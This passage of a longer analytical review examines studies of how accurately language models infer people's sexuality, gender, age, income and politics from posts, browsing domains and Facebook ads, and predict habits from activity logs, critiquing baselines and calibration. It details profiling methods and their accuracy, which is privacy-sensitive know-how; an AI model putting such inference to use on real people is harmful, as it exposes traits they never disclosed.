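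The model probably gave too much weight to clues and too little to the base rate. Suppose an essay contains something that gay and bisexual people write four times as often as straight people. Judged by that clue alone, the odds are four to one that the author isn't straight. But if 93 of every 100 people in the group are straight, the odds are 93 to 28 that the author is straight, a 77% chance.

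Although the model is correct for 67% of people, it is wrong about most of those it labels gay or bisexual. In a group of 100 people, 7 of whom aren't straight, it would make 33 errors. At best, it would label all 7 correctly, and the 33 errors would all be straight people labeled gay or bisexual. Only 7 of the 40 people with such a label would then have the right one.

The gender result is much more convincing. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 88% when the researchers removed profiles containing words that gave away the author's gender, and it was still 80% on a separate set of student essays on fixed topics.

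The model picked the right age group more often than always guessing the most common group would have, but its Brier score was slightly worse than the score from using each group's share of the population as its probability. When the model was wrong, it had given its answer too high a probability. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), covered in the later section on stated confidence, reports the same problem for newer models.

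### Why recalibration barely changed the accuracy

The researchers then corrected the model's probabilities with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with the share of predictions at similar probabilities that were correct, without reversing the order of the probabilities. The average Brier score fell from 0.35 to 0.24, but accuracy rose only from 76% to 77%.

Suppose a model always gives its preferred answer to a two-answer question a probability of 95% and is right 66% of the time. The correction lowers each 95% to 66%. This reduces the Brier score from 0.62 to 0.45 but leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability.

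The model's preferred answers all stay the same because 66% is still more than half, so its accuracy also stays the same. Accuracy can change only if the correction moves some people's probabilities across 50%, and even then some answers will change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

Recalibration should have raised accuracy for sexuality to at least 93%, because "straight" should be the most likely answer for almost everyone once the probabilities reflect a base rate of 93%. The reported accuracy after recalibration is 70%. The baselines for sexuality are also inconsistent. If 93% of a group share an answer, predicting the group's shares for everyone gives a Brier score of at most 0.14, but the reported score is 0.29, which would fit a share of about 83%. With either share, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than always giving the most common answer. Sexuality and age account for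 over 80% of the total reduction in Brier scores, so these inconsistencies make the average improvement less certain than it looks. For education and ethnicity, recalibration made the scores slightly worse.

### Newer models and people's own answers

The researchers found no clear gain from using GPT-4-turbo instead of GPT-3.5. A later study, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model but far less text. It asked three models to infer the author's attributes from the text of single posts, which averaged 92 characters. The 10,000 posts came from 1,000 Twitter users who had described themselves in a survey.

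Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about race for 79% of the posts it answered, the same accuracy as always answering "White". It correctly identified the race of 96% of White authors but only 17% of Black and 22% of Hispanic authors. It did better than always giving the most common answer on gender (69% against 54%) and slightly better on political ideology (35% against 31%), but not on the other six attributes, which included age, education and income. The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined to answer for 76% to 99% of the posts, depending on the attribute, whereas GPT-4 refused none of the Reddit requests in 2023.

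In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that could browse the web, the account names of 1,384 people who had taken part in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o was right about gender for 78% of them, age for 72%, socioeconomic status for 88% and political orientation for 59%. The figures for o3 were 79% for gender, 90% for age, 65% for socioeconomic status and 42% for political orientation.

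The researchers compare these results with random guessing, which is too weak a baseline because some of the categories are so broad. Everyone from 25 to 64 falls into a single age group, and the median age of the original sample was 33. The researchers also merged lower middle, middle and upper middle class into one category, and everyone from somewhat liberal to somewhat conservative into another. Always answering "middle class" might do as well as GPT-4o's 88%, and without knowing the share of people in each class, we can't tell whether the model inferred anything about class from the accounts. The gender result is easier to interpret because about 55% of the original sample were women, so 78% is a real gain over always answering "woman".

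The results also varied a lot with how the researchers phrased the request. For the same people, o3's accuracy on socioeconomic status ranged from 18% to 65% depending on the phrasing, and the researchers reported results from the phrasing that had worked relatively well overall. The age of the survey may also have lowered the models' accuracy, because a 20-year-old student in 2018 would have been in the 25 to 64 age group by 2025.

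People's reactions to a model's guesses about them can make it seem more accurate than it is when checked against records. In *The Neighborhood* (ICWSM 2026), Yu, Símon and Wilson had 262 people spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network, where they could set up a profile, post, comment and like. Of these, 218 received a report of what GPT-4o had inferred about them and rated its accuracy. Many were surprised or impressed, but according to the recruitment service's records, the model was right about gender for 78% and about age for only 43%. It tended to guess too young, and several participants said they were happy about that.

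Participants rated the inferences about their region as more accurate than those about their age, but some had typed their location into their profile, so the model only had to copy it. Others had given false details on purpose. People also can't easily tell in advance what they reveal. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans did only a little better than chance when asked what could be inferred from short texts.

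The table puts these results side by side.

| Test and model | Standard of truth | Sex or gender | Age | Education | Income or class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 | readers of the same comments | 98% | 78% | 68% | 63% |
| Du and colleagues, GPT-5 | invented profiles | 96% | 85% | 84% | 79% |
| Dating profiles, GPT-3.5 | people's own answers | 86% | 66% | 79% | not tested |
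| Alizadeh and colleagues, GPT-4o | people's own answers | 78% | 72% | not tested | 88% |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, o3 | people's own answers | 79% | 90% | not tested | 65% |
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o | recruitment records | 78% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| Pagan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | people's own answers | 69% | no better than the commonest answer | no better than the commonest answer | no better than the commonest answer |

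Only the gender results can be compared across tests, and only roughly, because the age groups and other classes differ from test to test. Accuracy on gender was between 69% and 86% when the correct answers came from the people themselves, and higher when they came from readers of the same text or from invented profiles. The amount of text also varied, so the source of the correct answers can't explain the whole difference. But the highest figures probably overstate the accuracy for an ordinary user.

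### Accounts with little activity

The same caution applies to people who post very little. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their system works less well for such people, and their Reddit sample averaged 857 posts and comments per person. In the simulated network, the ratings from people who did nothing beyond creating a profile looked much like random guessing. More active people gave better ratings, but the correlation was only 0.09, and the pattern did not hold above 25 interactions. Yu and colleagues think this is because the most active participants often liked many posts in quick bursts, perhaps indiscriminately.

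A model may still guess a person's attributes when it has little evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 accounts for invented people, and the platform suspended 21 of them. Only the name and profile picture were visible on the suspended accounts, but the models were about as accurate on gender and politics for these as for the open accounts. They had apparently relied on names and pictures for the open accounts too. A name reveals some attributes much better than others. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT models given only the names of 263 Twitter users were right about gender for 94%, race or ethnicity for 69% and age group for 35%. They got all three right for only 23%, about what one would expect if the errors were independent (0.94 × 0.69 × 0.35).

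Among the 27 invented accounts that survived, the GPT models were less accurate about the age and socioeconomic status of women than of men. GPT-4o was less accurate about the politics of conservatives, and o3 about the politics of liberals, while a small Llama model classified no accounts as female. Neither GPT model correctly inferred socioeconomic status for accounts that had no profile picture or followed nobody. None of these differences was statistically significant, and most disappeared among the 1,384 real accounts. The researchers suggest that the models may be biased against people who post little, but with 27 accounts this is only a hypothesis. Some differences also remained among the more active real accounts, where GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognizing conservatives and o3 was better at identifying men than women.

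## Personal profiles from browsing records and advertisements

People who never post anything online still leave records. An internet provider can see which sites a customer's devices contact, and a browser extension can read the advertisements on every page its user opens. Neither record contains anything the person wrote, so a model can't use clues such as slang or job titles. It can only infer traits from who usually visits those sites or sees those advertisements.

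### A week of visited domains

Jeong and colleagues tested what a model can infer from domain lists, which contain the names of the sites contacted but not the pages or search terms. They based their invented users on 50 profiles from a public collection, each with 32 characteristics ranging from age and health insurance to mannerisms. For each profile they picked five characteristics at random, and GPT-4o wrote three to five search queries for each of seven sessions representing a week. Each of the five characteristics had to show in at least one query. A research agent carried out the queries while the researchers logged the domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the lists for 35 of the profiles, along with three worked examples, and guessed as many of the 32 characteristics as it could.

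In one worked example, the agent for a retired Catholic environmental scientist visited the Catholic Climate Covenant, a seed exchange and a site on programmes for the elderly. A real retired scientist's browsing over a week would probably include far more email, news and weather. The sites fit the profile so neatly because GPT-4o wrote the queries to match it, so the study mainly measures how well one language model can infer a profile from queries that another generated from it. In *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), another study of simulated browsing, detailed persona prompts and encouragement to explore raised an outside judge's score for how well the browsing matched the persona from about 0.6 to about 0.85.

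Jeong and colleagues report their highest scores for health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90), employment status (0.88) and language spoken at home (0.86). These are averages of a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1, not shares of correct answers, and the paper gives no base rates. In the United States, more than 90% of people have health insurance and more than 90% of adults are not veterans. In the paper's worked examples, all three people are non-veterans, and the two whose insurance status is printed are both insured. A model that ignored the domains and always answered "insured" and "non-veteran" might have scored about as well.

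The scoring is also lenient. For answers of several words, it measures how close two phrases are in meaning, and "with health insurance coverage" is probably quite close to its opposite by that measure. For income, the score falls in proportion to the error and reaches zero when the guess is off by $200,000. Income scored between 0.66 and 0.70, so the average guess was wrong by at least $60,000.

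The table shows the results by category. The last column comes from a test in which the agent also ran decoy queries written for a persona with conflicting traits.

| Category | Model's usual confidence | Average score, three sessions | Average score, seven sessions | Median score, seven sessions | Median score with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational | 0.8–1.0 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
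| Psychographic (Big Five, politics) | 0.6–0.8 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Behavioural (lifestyle, mannerisms, quirks) | 0.6–0.8 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Demographic | 0.8–1.0 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The demographic averages don't fit the scores for individual characteristics. Thirteen of the sixteen demographic characteristics scored at least 0.66, and three of those scored far higher, so the average should be at least 0.60 even if the remaining three scored zero. The paper also gives the demographic median as 0.90 in one place and 0.44 in another. Perhaps the researchers mixed up some labels, or counted missing answers as zero in only one of the calculations.

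This makes the comparison with confidence hard to interpret. The model's high confidence about demographic traits was reasonable if the individual scores are right, but if the average of 0.45 is right, this was the category in which it did worst. For psychographic and behavioural traits, confidence was clearly higher than the scores, but a similarity of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of being right. The prompt printed in the paper also tells the model not to give confidence levels, so the reported ones must come from some other step.

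Scores for psychographic traits varied the most, from 0 to 1, and their average of 0.56 is unimpressive. On a five-level scale, a guess of "average" for any Big Five trait is never more than two levels off, so it always scores at least 0.5, and would score 0.7 on average if all five levels were equally common.

Gemini did better with longer observation, scoring above 0.7 on six to ten characteristics for most personas after three sessions and on twelve to fourteen after seven. Part of this gain follows from the design, because GPT-4o spread the five planted characteristics over the whole week and some may not have appeared in the first three sessions. Characteristics that the researchers had not selected also often scored above 0.5. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that browsing reveals more than the queries were meant to, but GPT-4o had access to the whole profile when it wrote the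 queries.

The decoys are the best evidence of what the model learned from the domains. Mixing in someone else's interests should make any inference that depends on the domains less accurate. The occupational scores fell, so the domains probably revealed something about work. The psychographic and behavioural scores hardly changed, which suggests that they came largely from typical answers and generous scoring.

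There is less evidence from actual browsing. Elsaghbini (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, found that short sessions are enough to tell users apart, but that features derived from a language model added little to the patterns of repeated visits. Recognizing a returning visitor is a different task from inferring their age or religion. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected Google searches, YouTube histories and ChatGPT conversations donated by 212 people in India. Searches were better evidence of religion and income, while conversations were better evidence of age, education and voting preference. In conversations from a larger group, the model's mistakes followed stereotypes, such as taking technical topics as a sign that the user was a man. A test on invented personas would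 largely miss such mistakes, because the model that writes the personas' queries probably shares the stereotypes of the model that infers traits from them.

### What the advertisements gave away

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026, analysed 435,314 advertisements that 891 real Facebook users saw between 2021 and 2023. The users were volunteers for the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project. They answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plugin that copied the advertisements in their feeds. Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement in words, guessed six of the user's attributes from each browsing session and noted its reasons. It then combined all its notes on each user into one profile.

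Chen and colleagues compared the results with two baselines drawn from Australian population statistics. One assigns everyone the most common answer in the population, but the volunteers were not typical Australians. For party preference, that answer was "Liberal–National Coalition", which only 3% of the volunteers preferred, while 37% preferred Labor. For gender, it was "female", although 64% of the volunteers were male. A stricter baseline, the most common answer among the volunteers themselves, can be calculated from the paper's breakdown of the sample.

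| Attribute | Possible answers | Most common answer in the population | Most common answer among the volunteers | Gemini 2.0 Flash, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 36% | 64% | 75% |
| Age | 7 | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| Employment | 3 | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Education | 3 | 22% | 42% | 45% |
| Party preference | 5 | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| Income | 12 | 9% | 16% | 9% |

The model did well on gender and very well on age. Its age guesses were off by 0.85 of a bracket on average, while answering "45–54" for everyone would have been off by about 1.6 brackets. On education and party, it beat the stricter baseline by about three percentage points, roughly the size of the sampling error. On income, it chose the correct bracket less often than always giving the most common answer would have, but its guesses were somewhat closer to the truth than a fixed guess (2.7 brackets off on average,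 against 3.1).

An outsider spying on a stranger doesn't know the make-up of the group and would have to rely on population figures. But a model can beat those figures without learning anything from the advertisements, because its default answer happens to suit well-educated, left-leaning volunteers.

Accuracy misses some of what the model picked up about politics. Chen and colleagues also report macro F1. For each possible answer, it combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with how many of the people who fit that answer it found. These scores are then averaged, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Answering "Labor" every time would score about 11%, and the model scored 24%. The advertisements therefore carried some information about party preference, but too little to add many correct answers.

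### A single session, and six human judges

Chen and colleagues conclude that an observer doesn't need to follow someone for long. A session in their data is a stretch of browsing with no gap of more than 389 seconds between advertisements, and the average session contains about seven advertisements. From a single session, Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred gender correctly 59% of the time, age 20%, income 10%, education 43%, employment 48% and party 35%.

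These figures are well above random guessing, the paper's comparison here, but most are no better than always giving the most common answer. If the sessions were spread evenly over the volunteers, that strategy would be right 64% of the time for gender, 37% for party, 42% for education and 21% for age. Only employment would be clearly above its baseline, which is 42% here because this test also included retired people. Heavy users contributed more sessions, so the true baselines may differ somewhat. Still, most of what the model could infer about age and gender came from combining each user's sessions, about 72 on average.

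Six people also judged 100 of the sessions. They saw the advertisements as images, while the models read Gemini's descriptions of them. The people identified gender correctly 74% of the time on average, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76% for GPT-5. With only 100 sessions, the differences between the people and the two newer models are too small to be meaningful. On political party, the people averaged 25% and no model exceeded 32%. Answering "Labor" every time would have been right for about 37% of a sample with this make-up.

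The models' largest lead was on education and employment. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51% on education and 53% on employment, compared with 34% and 38% for the humans. Much of that lead seems to come from giving common answers more often. GPT-4o was right about education for 46% of the sessions, 12 points more than the humans, but both scored 25% on macro F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro still led slightly on that measure, with 31%. The human judges may have spread their guesses over more answers because they didn't expect three quarters of the volunteers to have a degree.

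GPT-5 inferred gender more accurately than the 2024 models did, which suggests that better models can infer more from the same advertisements. There is no such trend for party or income. None of the models were asked how confident they were.

### The platform's own guesses

An advertiser chooses an audience, such as women aged 25 to 34, and the platform's software then picks the people in it who seem most likely to respond. Baiyu Chen explains in UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) that advertising systems deliver advertisements according to people's inferred profiles and behaviour, so the ones a person sees are not random. The advertisements a language model is given therefore already reflect another system's inferences about the user.

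Some of that sorting involves no inference. According to *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?* (2020), Facebook takes age, gender, education and location from what users enter in their profiles, and infers other things from their activity on Facebook and on outside pages that use its tools. A 70-year-old may see an advertisement for a retirement village because they gave Facebook their date of birth. A model that concludes from the advertisement that the user is about 70 has only recovered information the user had already given Facebook.

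This would explain why the model did best on age and gender. It explains the education result less well, because education is also in the profile, yet the model gained almost nothing there. Perhaps many users leave that field blank, or few advertisers choose their audience by education. Party preference is a different case because Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the options for targeting people by political belief in 2022, partway through the data collection. The delivery software can still learn which users respond to political advertisements, but the signal is probably weaker.

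The advertisements a user receives also reflect only part of what the platform assumes about them. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018) covers more than 5,000 users and finds that at most 23% of the interests Facebook had assigned to them were related to the advertisements they received.

### How often advertising profiles were wrong

Most of the evidence on how accurate these profiles are is several years old. Accuracy varies with the kind of claim, and platforms did fairly well on basic facts. In *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018), users checked what Google displayed about them. Among women signed in to Google, it showed the right sex for 61%, the wrong sex for 9% and no answer for 30%. When it gave an answer, it was therefore right about 87% of the time.

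Data on interests and purchases were less reliable. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, had 183 American Facebook users rate attributes attached to their accounts. Some attributes came from Facebook and others from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people. Facebook did not show users the brokers' attributes, so the researchers ran a separate advertisement for each of the 507 attributes. Only users with that attribute attached to their accounts could receive the advertisement.

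The participants called 25.3% of Facebook's own attributes and 40.5% of the brokers' attributes "not at all accurate". The brokers' figure was 26% for purchasing behaviour, 47% for income and wealth, and 61% for cars. One unemployed student appeared as a top executive. Participants thought that about a quarter of the imperfect broker attributes had described them accurately in the past, so some of the errors were outdated information. People can also misremember what they bought or misjudge their own wealth, so these percentages are approximate. *Meta's ad targeting may be producing inaccurate results, study suggests* (Konstantinovic, 2022) describes a later study of 146 test accounts, which found that about 29% of the interests Facebook inferred were irrelevant or wrong.

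Data brokers were least accurate on facts that platforms can simply ask users for, such as age and gender. *What do they know about me?* (2015) reports many errors in profiles from three data companies, and *Towards Data Quality Assessment in Online Advertising* (2017) gives accuracies between 29% and 49% for age and gender labels from established providers. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (2019), Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield compared brokers' ready-made audience segments with an Australian survey panel. On average, 42.3% of the people that 14 brokers labelled as men were men. For men aged 25 to 54 the figure was 24.4%, compared with 26.5% for internet users chosen at random. The chance rates come from general population statistics, however, so the brokers were worse than chance only if the panel had a similar make-up.

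Percentages from the same study can also mislead without their base rates. The segments for people interested in sports, fitness and travel were right 87%, 82% and 73% of the time, far more often than those for gender, but 67%, 48% and 56% of Australians have those interests anyway. Accuracy on gender was lower in households with children (37%) than in those without (51%), probably because families share devices, a problem discussed in a later section.

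Advertising platforms that optimized delivery did much better than the segments alone. When Neumann and colleagues asked six of them to reach men aged 25 to 54, an average of 59% of the advertisements reached the right group. The advertisements a person sees can therefore provide better information about that person than the segments brokers sell, especially when the platform knows its users' stated age and gender.

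In The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, Neumann says that many brokers' profiles were no better in 2024 than eight years earlier, and the chief privacy officer of the broker Acxiom calls the company's inferences "informed guesses". The article also points to a commercial reason for the errors, since brokers can earn more from a person who appears in more categories. A former advertising executive describes seeing one person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that the platforms still publish no estimates of accuracy and that outside audits disagree.

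### Insight into the person, or recovery of a label

How a model arrives at a correct answer makes little difference to privacy. A browser extension that correctly infers someone's age from advertisements reveals it even if Facebook already had that information. How the model reached its answer matters when the answer is wrong, or when someone treats the model's profile as independent evidence.

Suppose a platform has the right gender for 87% of its users, and a model always infers the platform's label correctly from the advertisements. The model will be 87% accurate, and wrong about every user the platform mislabelled. A model that didn't rely only on the platform's label would get some of those users right. The overall score can't distinguish the two models, so a test would need to measure accuracy among the mislabelled users.

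Chen and colleagues had the volunteers' answers but not the platform's labels, so they couldn't run this test. It looks feasible, since Venkatadri and colleagues collected Facebook's attributes directly from their participants' accounts. Until someone combines the two methods, recovery is the likelier explanation for the results on age and gender, because Facebook has that information and advertisers use it. The results on party and education are weak, so there is little insight to explain there. Agreement between a profile inferred from advertisements and the platform's own profile confirms very little, because the platform's profile partly determined which advertisements people saw.

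## Predicting habits and next actions from activity logs

Researchers can test a claim about a habit directly against later logs, without asking the person anything, but they can't test a claim about a trait this way. Suppose a model is given someone's phone log and outputs the claim that they order coffee through an app on most weekday mornings. If "most" means about 70%, the log for the next ten weekdays should show about seven orders. Someone who orders on only 10% of weekdays would make about one. If researchers accept the claim when the log shows at least four orders, and the days are independent, they will reject the claim about 1% of the time for the first person and accept it about 1% of the time for the second.

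Checking predictions against an activity log has two weaknesses. Logs have gaps, so a correct prediction that someone will buy coffee looks wrong if they pay in cash. A correct prediction may also need no insight, because anyone could make it by counting past orders. A model should therefore have to beat a frequency baseline, which predicts from how often the person has done something before.

### Likes and dislikes on a news site

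*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker et al., 2026) included such a baseline. The study used reactions from RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site where registered users can like or dislike one another's comments. A model received between 3 and 72 of a user's past reactions, with the comments, and predicted the user's reaction to the next comment. The test covered 13,759 reactions by 783 users and excluded the most active fifth of the site's users. Three quarters of the comments were in Luxembourgish, and the model did not receive the articles they belonged to.

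The researchers used two small open-weight models, the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Ministral 3. They measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave to "1" (like) and "0" (dislike) as its next output, rather than asking it for a confidence score. The frequency baseline used the user's past share of likes as its predicted probability of a like.

| Method | Correct | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
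|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 3B | 49.1% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.6% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | not available | not available | not available | not available |

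Without extra training, the 8B model was right less often than the frequency rule, and its confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong. Its Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for giving every reaction a probability of 0.5. Its average confidence was 0.74 and its accuracy was 0.54. That gap equals its calibration error, so the model was overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

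The frequency rule, which uses a user's own share of likes, does slightly worse than a constant prediction because three or four reactions are too few to estimate that share well. Likes made up 61% of all reactions, so always answering "like" would be right about 61% of the time, and a constant probability of 0.61 would have a Brier score of 0.24.

The untuned models found some signal in the comments. The 3B model ranked a randomly chosen like above a randomly chosen dislike 61% of the time and the 8B model 59%, against 55% for the frequency rule. Their better ranking but lower accuracy suggests that both models answered "dislike" far too often, which recalibration could partly correct.

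Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, changed the results much more than model size did. The researchers trained both models on 57,185 reactions from 3,247 other users. The 8B model's accuracy rose by 22 percentage points, its calibration error fell to 0.006, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers grew from 3 points to 12. Before fine-tuning, a longer history made this model more accurate but less confident, whereas afterwards it increased both accuracy and confidence.

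No test user was in the training data, so the model can't have learned their individual habits during training. It may have learned how to use a person's history, or only what readers of this site tend to like. The researchers split the data by user but not by comment, so a test comment could also have appeared in training with other people's votes. A baseline that used each comment's general popularity would show how much of the gain comes from information about the individual.

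The low accuracy did not carry over to a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Schwager and colleagues ran this fast commercial model without training it and with its reasoning switched off, and it beat both the frequency rule and always predicting "like". It is unknown whether the model is also overconfident, because Google's interface does not reveal its probabilities and the researchers did not ask it to state its confidence in words or numbers.

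### Where someone goes next

A stronger model can still lose to counting. Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, used a week of location data from smartphone apps in Shenzhen, China. For each of 1,000 residents, GPT-5.5 ranked 100 places by how likely the person was to stop there next on a Monday afternoon. (The abstract names GPT-5 as the main model, but the methods section and the results name GPT-5.5.)

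GPT-5.5's first choice of where a person would go on a Monday was right 5.6% of the time when it saw only that day's movements and 18.5% when it also saw the six days before. A rule that ranks places by how often and how recently the person had visited them was right 33.0% of the time. In 55% of cases, the person went somewhere they had already been that week. In those cases, counting visits found the right place 55% of the time, and GPT-5.5 found it 33% of the time. For places new to the record, GPT-5.5 was right 0.4% of the time, less than the 1% expected from guessing. The six days included no earlier Monday, so neither method could have picked up a weekly routine.

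The counting rule beat GPT-5.5 in the main test, but GPT-5.5 did better with a different list of candidates. In the main test, the 99 wrong answers were the places nearest to the person, which made the right answer the farthest of the hundred in 62% of cases. GPT-5.5 tends to favour nearby places, so the distances in its prompt misled it. When the researchers filled the list with popular places from all over the city, GPT-5.5 was right for 64.3% of 300 people and the counting rule for 43.8%. But on that list, always picking the nearest place was right about 65% of the time, with no other information about the person.

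The comparison is fairest when the prompt omits the distances. On the list of nearby places, GPT-5.5 then scored 29.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.3%, against 32.0% for the counting rule on the same people. On the list of popular places, GPT-5.5 scored 42.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.7%, against 43.8% for the counting rule. With 300 people, these differences are too small to show that either method is better, so the models did about as well as a count of past visits.

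Telling GPT-5.5 a person's age, gender, occupation and income made no detectable difference to its accuracy. Giving it someone else's details lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 15.0% in a subset of 800 people. A wrongly inferred attribute could therefore make later predictions about the same person less accurate, even though a correct one helps little when the model already has their activity history.

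Older results suggest that general improvements in models help only slightly with this task. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Next Location Predictors* (2024), GPT-4o predicted the next location correctly about 20% of the time on three datasets, compared with 18% to 20% for GPT-3.5.

### What someone does next on their phone

Phone use offers many more possible next steps. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 95 people in China write down, over one month, what they were about to do on their phones. Models had to predict the app and the purpose from the user's profile, the time, the type of place and up to 20 recent entries. GPT-4.1 was right 7.2% of the time, and the best of six untuned models was right 12.8% of the time. Twenty people who tried the same task on 400 of the entries were right 30.3% of the time. Training on 16,000 entries from these users again helped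 a great deal, raising the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 3.1% to 26.0%.

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used a month of screenshots from the phones of 20 people, recorded in 2021. A model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The system had to predict a person's next eight actions, which cover about two minutes, from the previous 16. Another model scored how similar the predictions were to the actual actions, from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 0.26, and 0.27 when it could also draw on relevant parts of the person's history. LongNAP, a smaller model trained separately for each person on their first two weeks of data, averaged 0.38.

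LongNAP scored at least 0.5, which means roughly the right actions with some details wrong, in 17.1% of cases. The researchers measured its confidence by drawing 20 predictions for each case and checking how similar they were. In the tenth of cases where the predictions agreed most, 25.9% reached 0.5. This confidence measure is therefore informative, but about three quarters of the most confident predictions scored below 0.5.

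Neither study reports a frequency baseline, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy simple counting would achieve. Counting might achieve a lot of it for some people. One participant used the phone almost exclusively to fill in surveys, and even Gemini scored 0.42 for this person.

### Knowing when a routine is due

An assistant that anticipates routines must also recognize when none is due. In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 91 FingerTip users for similar actions repeated at similar hours in similar settings, and human annotators checked the results. Most users mainly made one-off requests. The average user had only three to five routine actions in the final fifth of their records, and some had none. Typical routines were signing in to an app, setting an alarm and checking the weather.

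The researchers then tested six models on 215 moments when a routine was due and 100 when none was. GPT-5.1 made a suggestion at 79% of the moments when a routine was due and at 62% of those when none was. Four of the other five models each made a suggestion at 94% to 98% of the moments when none was due. The fifth did so at only 31%, but it also missed over 40% of the routines that were due.

Counting works better here as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability*, let a fixed rule decide whether to make a suggestion and used the language model only to word it. The rule groups similar past actions and requires a minimum number of repetitions, some of them in the current setting. Each repetition in that setting then adds

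exp(−d² / 2σ²)

to a total, where d is the difference in hours between its time of day and the present one, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If no group's total is high enough, the assistant makes no suggestion. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, the published scores imply suggestions at about 80% of the moments when a routine was due and 36% of the others. That is as many correct suggestions as GPT-5.1 made, with far fewer false alarms. The comparison flatters the rule somewhat, because Lyu and colleagues had used much the same criteria to find the routines in the first place.

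### From one event to a habit

The rule counts the times a person did something but not the similar occasions when they didn't, which matter a great deal. Suppose a log shows one coffee order, at 8:10 on a Tuesday, and a model infers that the person buys coffee on the way to work. Assume that one person in ten has this habit and orders on 70% of weekdays, while everyone else orders on 10%.

Someone with the habit is then seven times as likely as someone without it to order on a given weekday (0.7/0.1), and a third as likely not to (0.3/0.9). The odds of the habit start at 1 to 9. Tuesday's order raises them to 7 to 9, a probability of 44%, so a model given only this event could rate the habit as plausible. If the log covers the whole working week and shows no other order, the probability falls to 1%.

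| Orders in five weekdays | Probability of the habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 99% |

Under these assumptions, four orders in one working week support the claim well, and three make it likely. Six orders in ten working days would make it 99% likely. Inferring a weekly habit takes about as many occasions, so observing five Mondays would take five weeks.

The real requirement is usually higher. Days in the same week often share a cause, as when someone visits a café every day because a conference is next door, so repetitions spread over several weeks are better evidence. A model that searches a whole log for patterns will also find some by chance. If someone has no habits and does each of fifty activities on one weekday in ten, there is a 35% chance that at least one activity will appear on three or more days of a given working week, and about a 2% chance that one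 will appear on four or more. Routines inferred from screenshots and interests inferred from a single chat request carry the same risk.

### Routines hidden in invented messages and calendars

Some systems also infer facts about a person from their routines. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 invented Americans. GPT-5.5 answered a life-story interview of over 100 questions for each of them, and the researchers extracted about 10,000 facts from the answers, including routines, goals and constraints. The model then wrote messages and calendar entries that hint at these facts without stating them. For example, a pharmacy pickup and a copay may point to an illness that no message names. Unrelated messages and appointments make up most of the logs.

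The benchmark has 4,810 questions that test five capabilities. The table gives average scores, which include partial credit. The cheaper models are GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Capability | Four cheaper models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, full credit in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a fact from one app | 76–89% | 95% | 85% |
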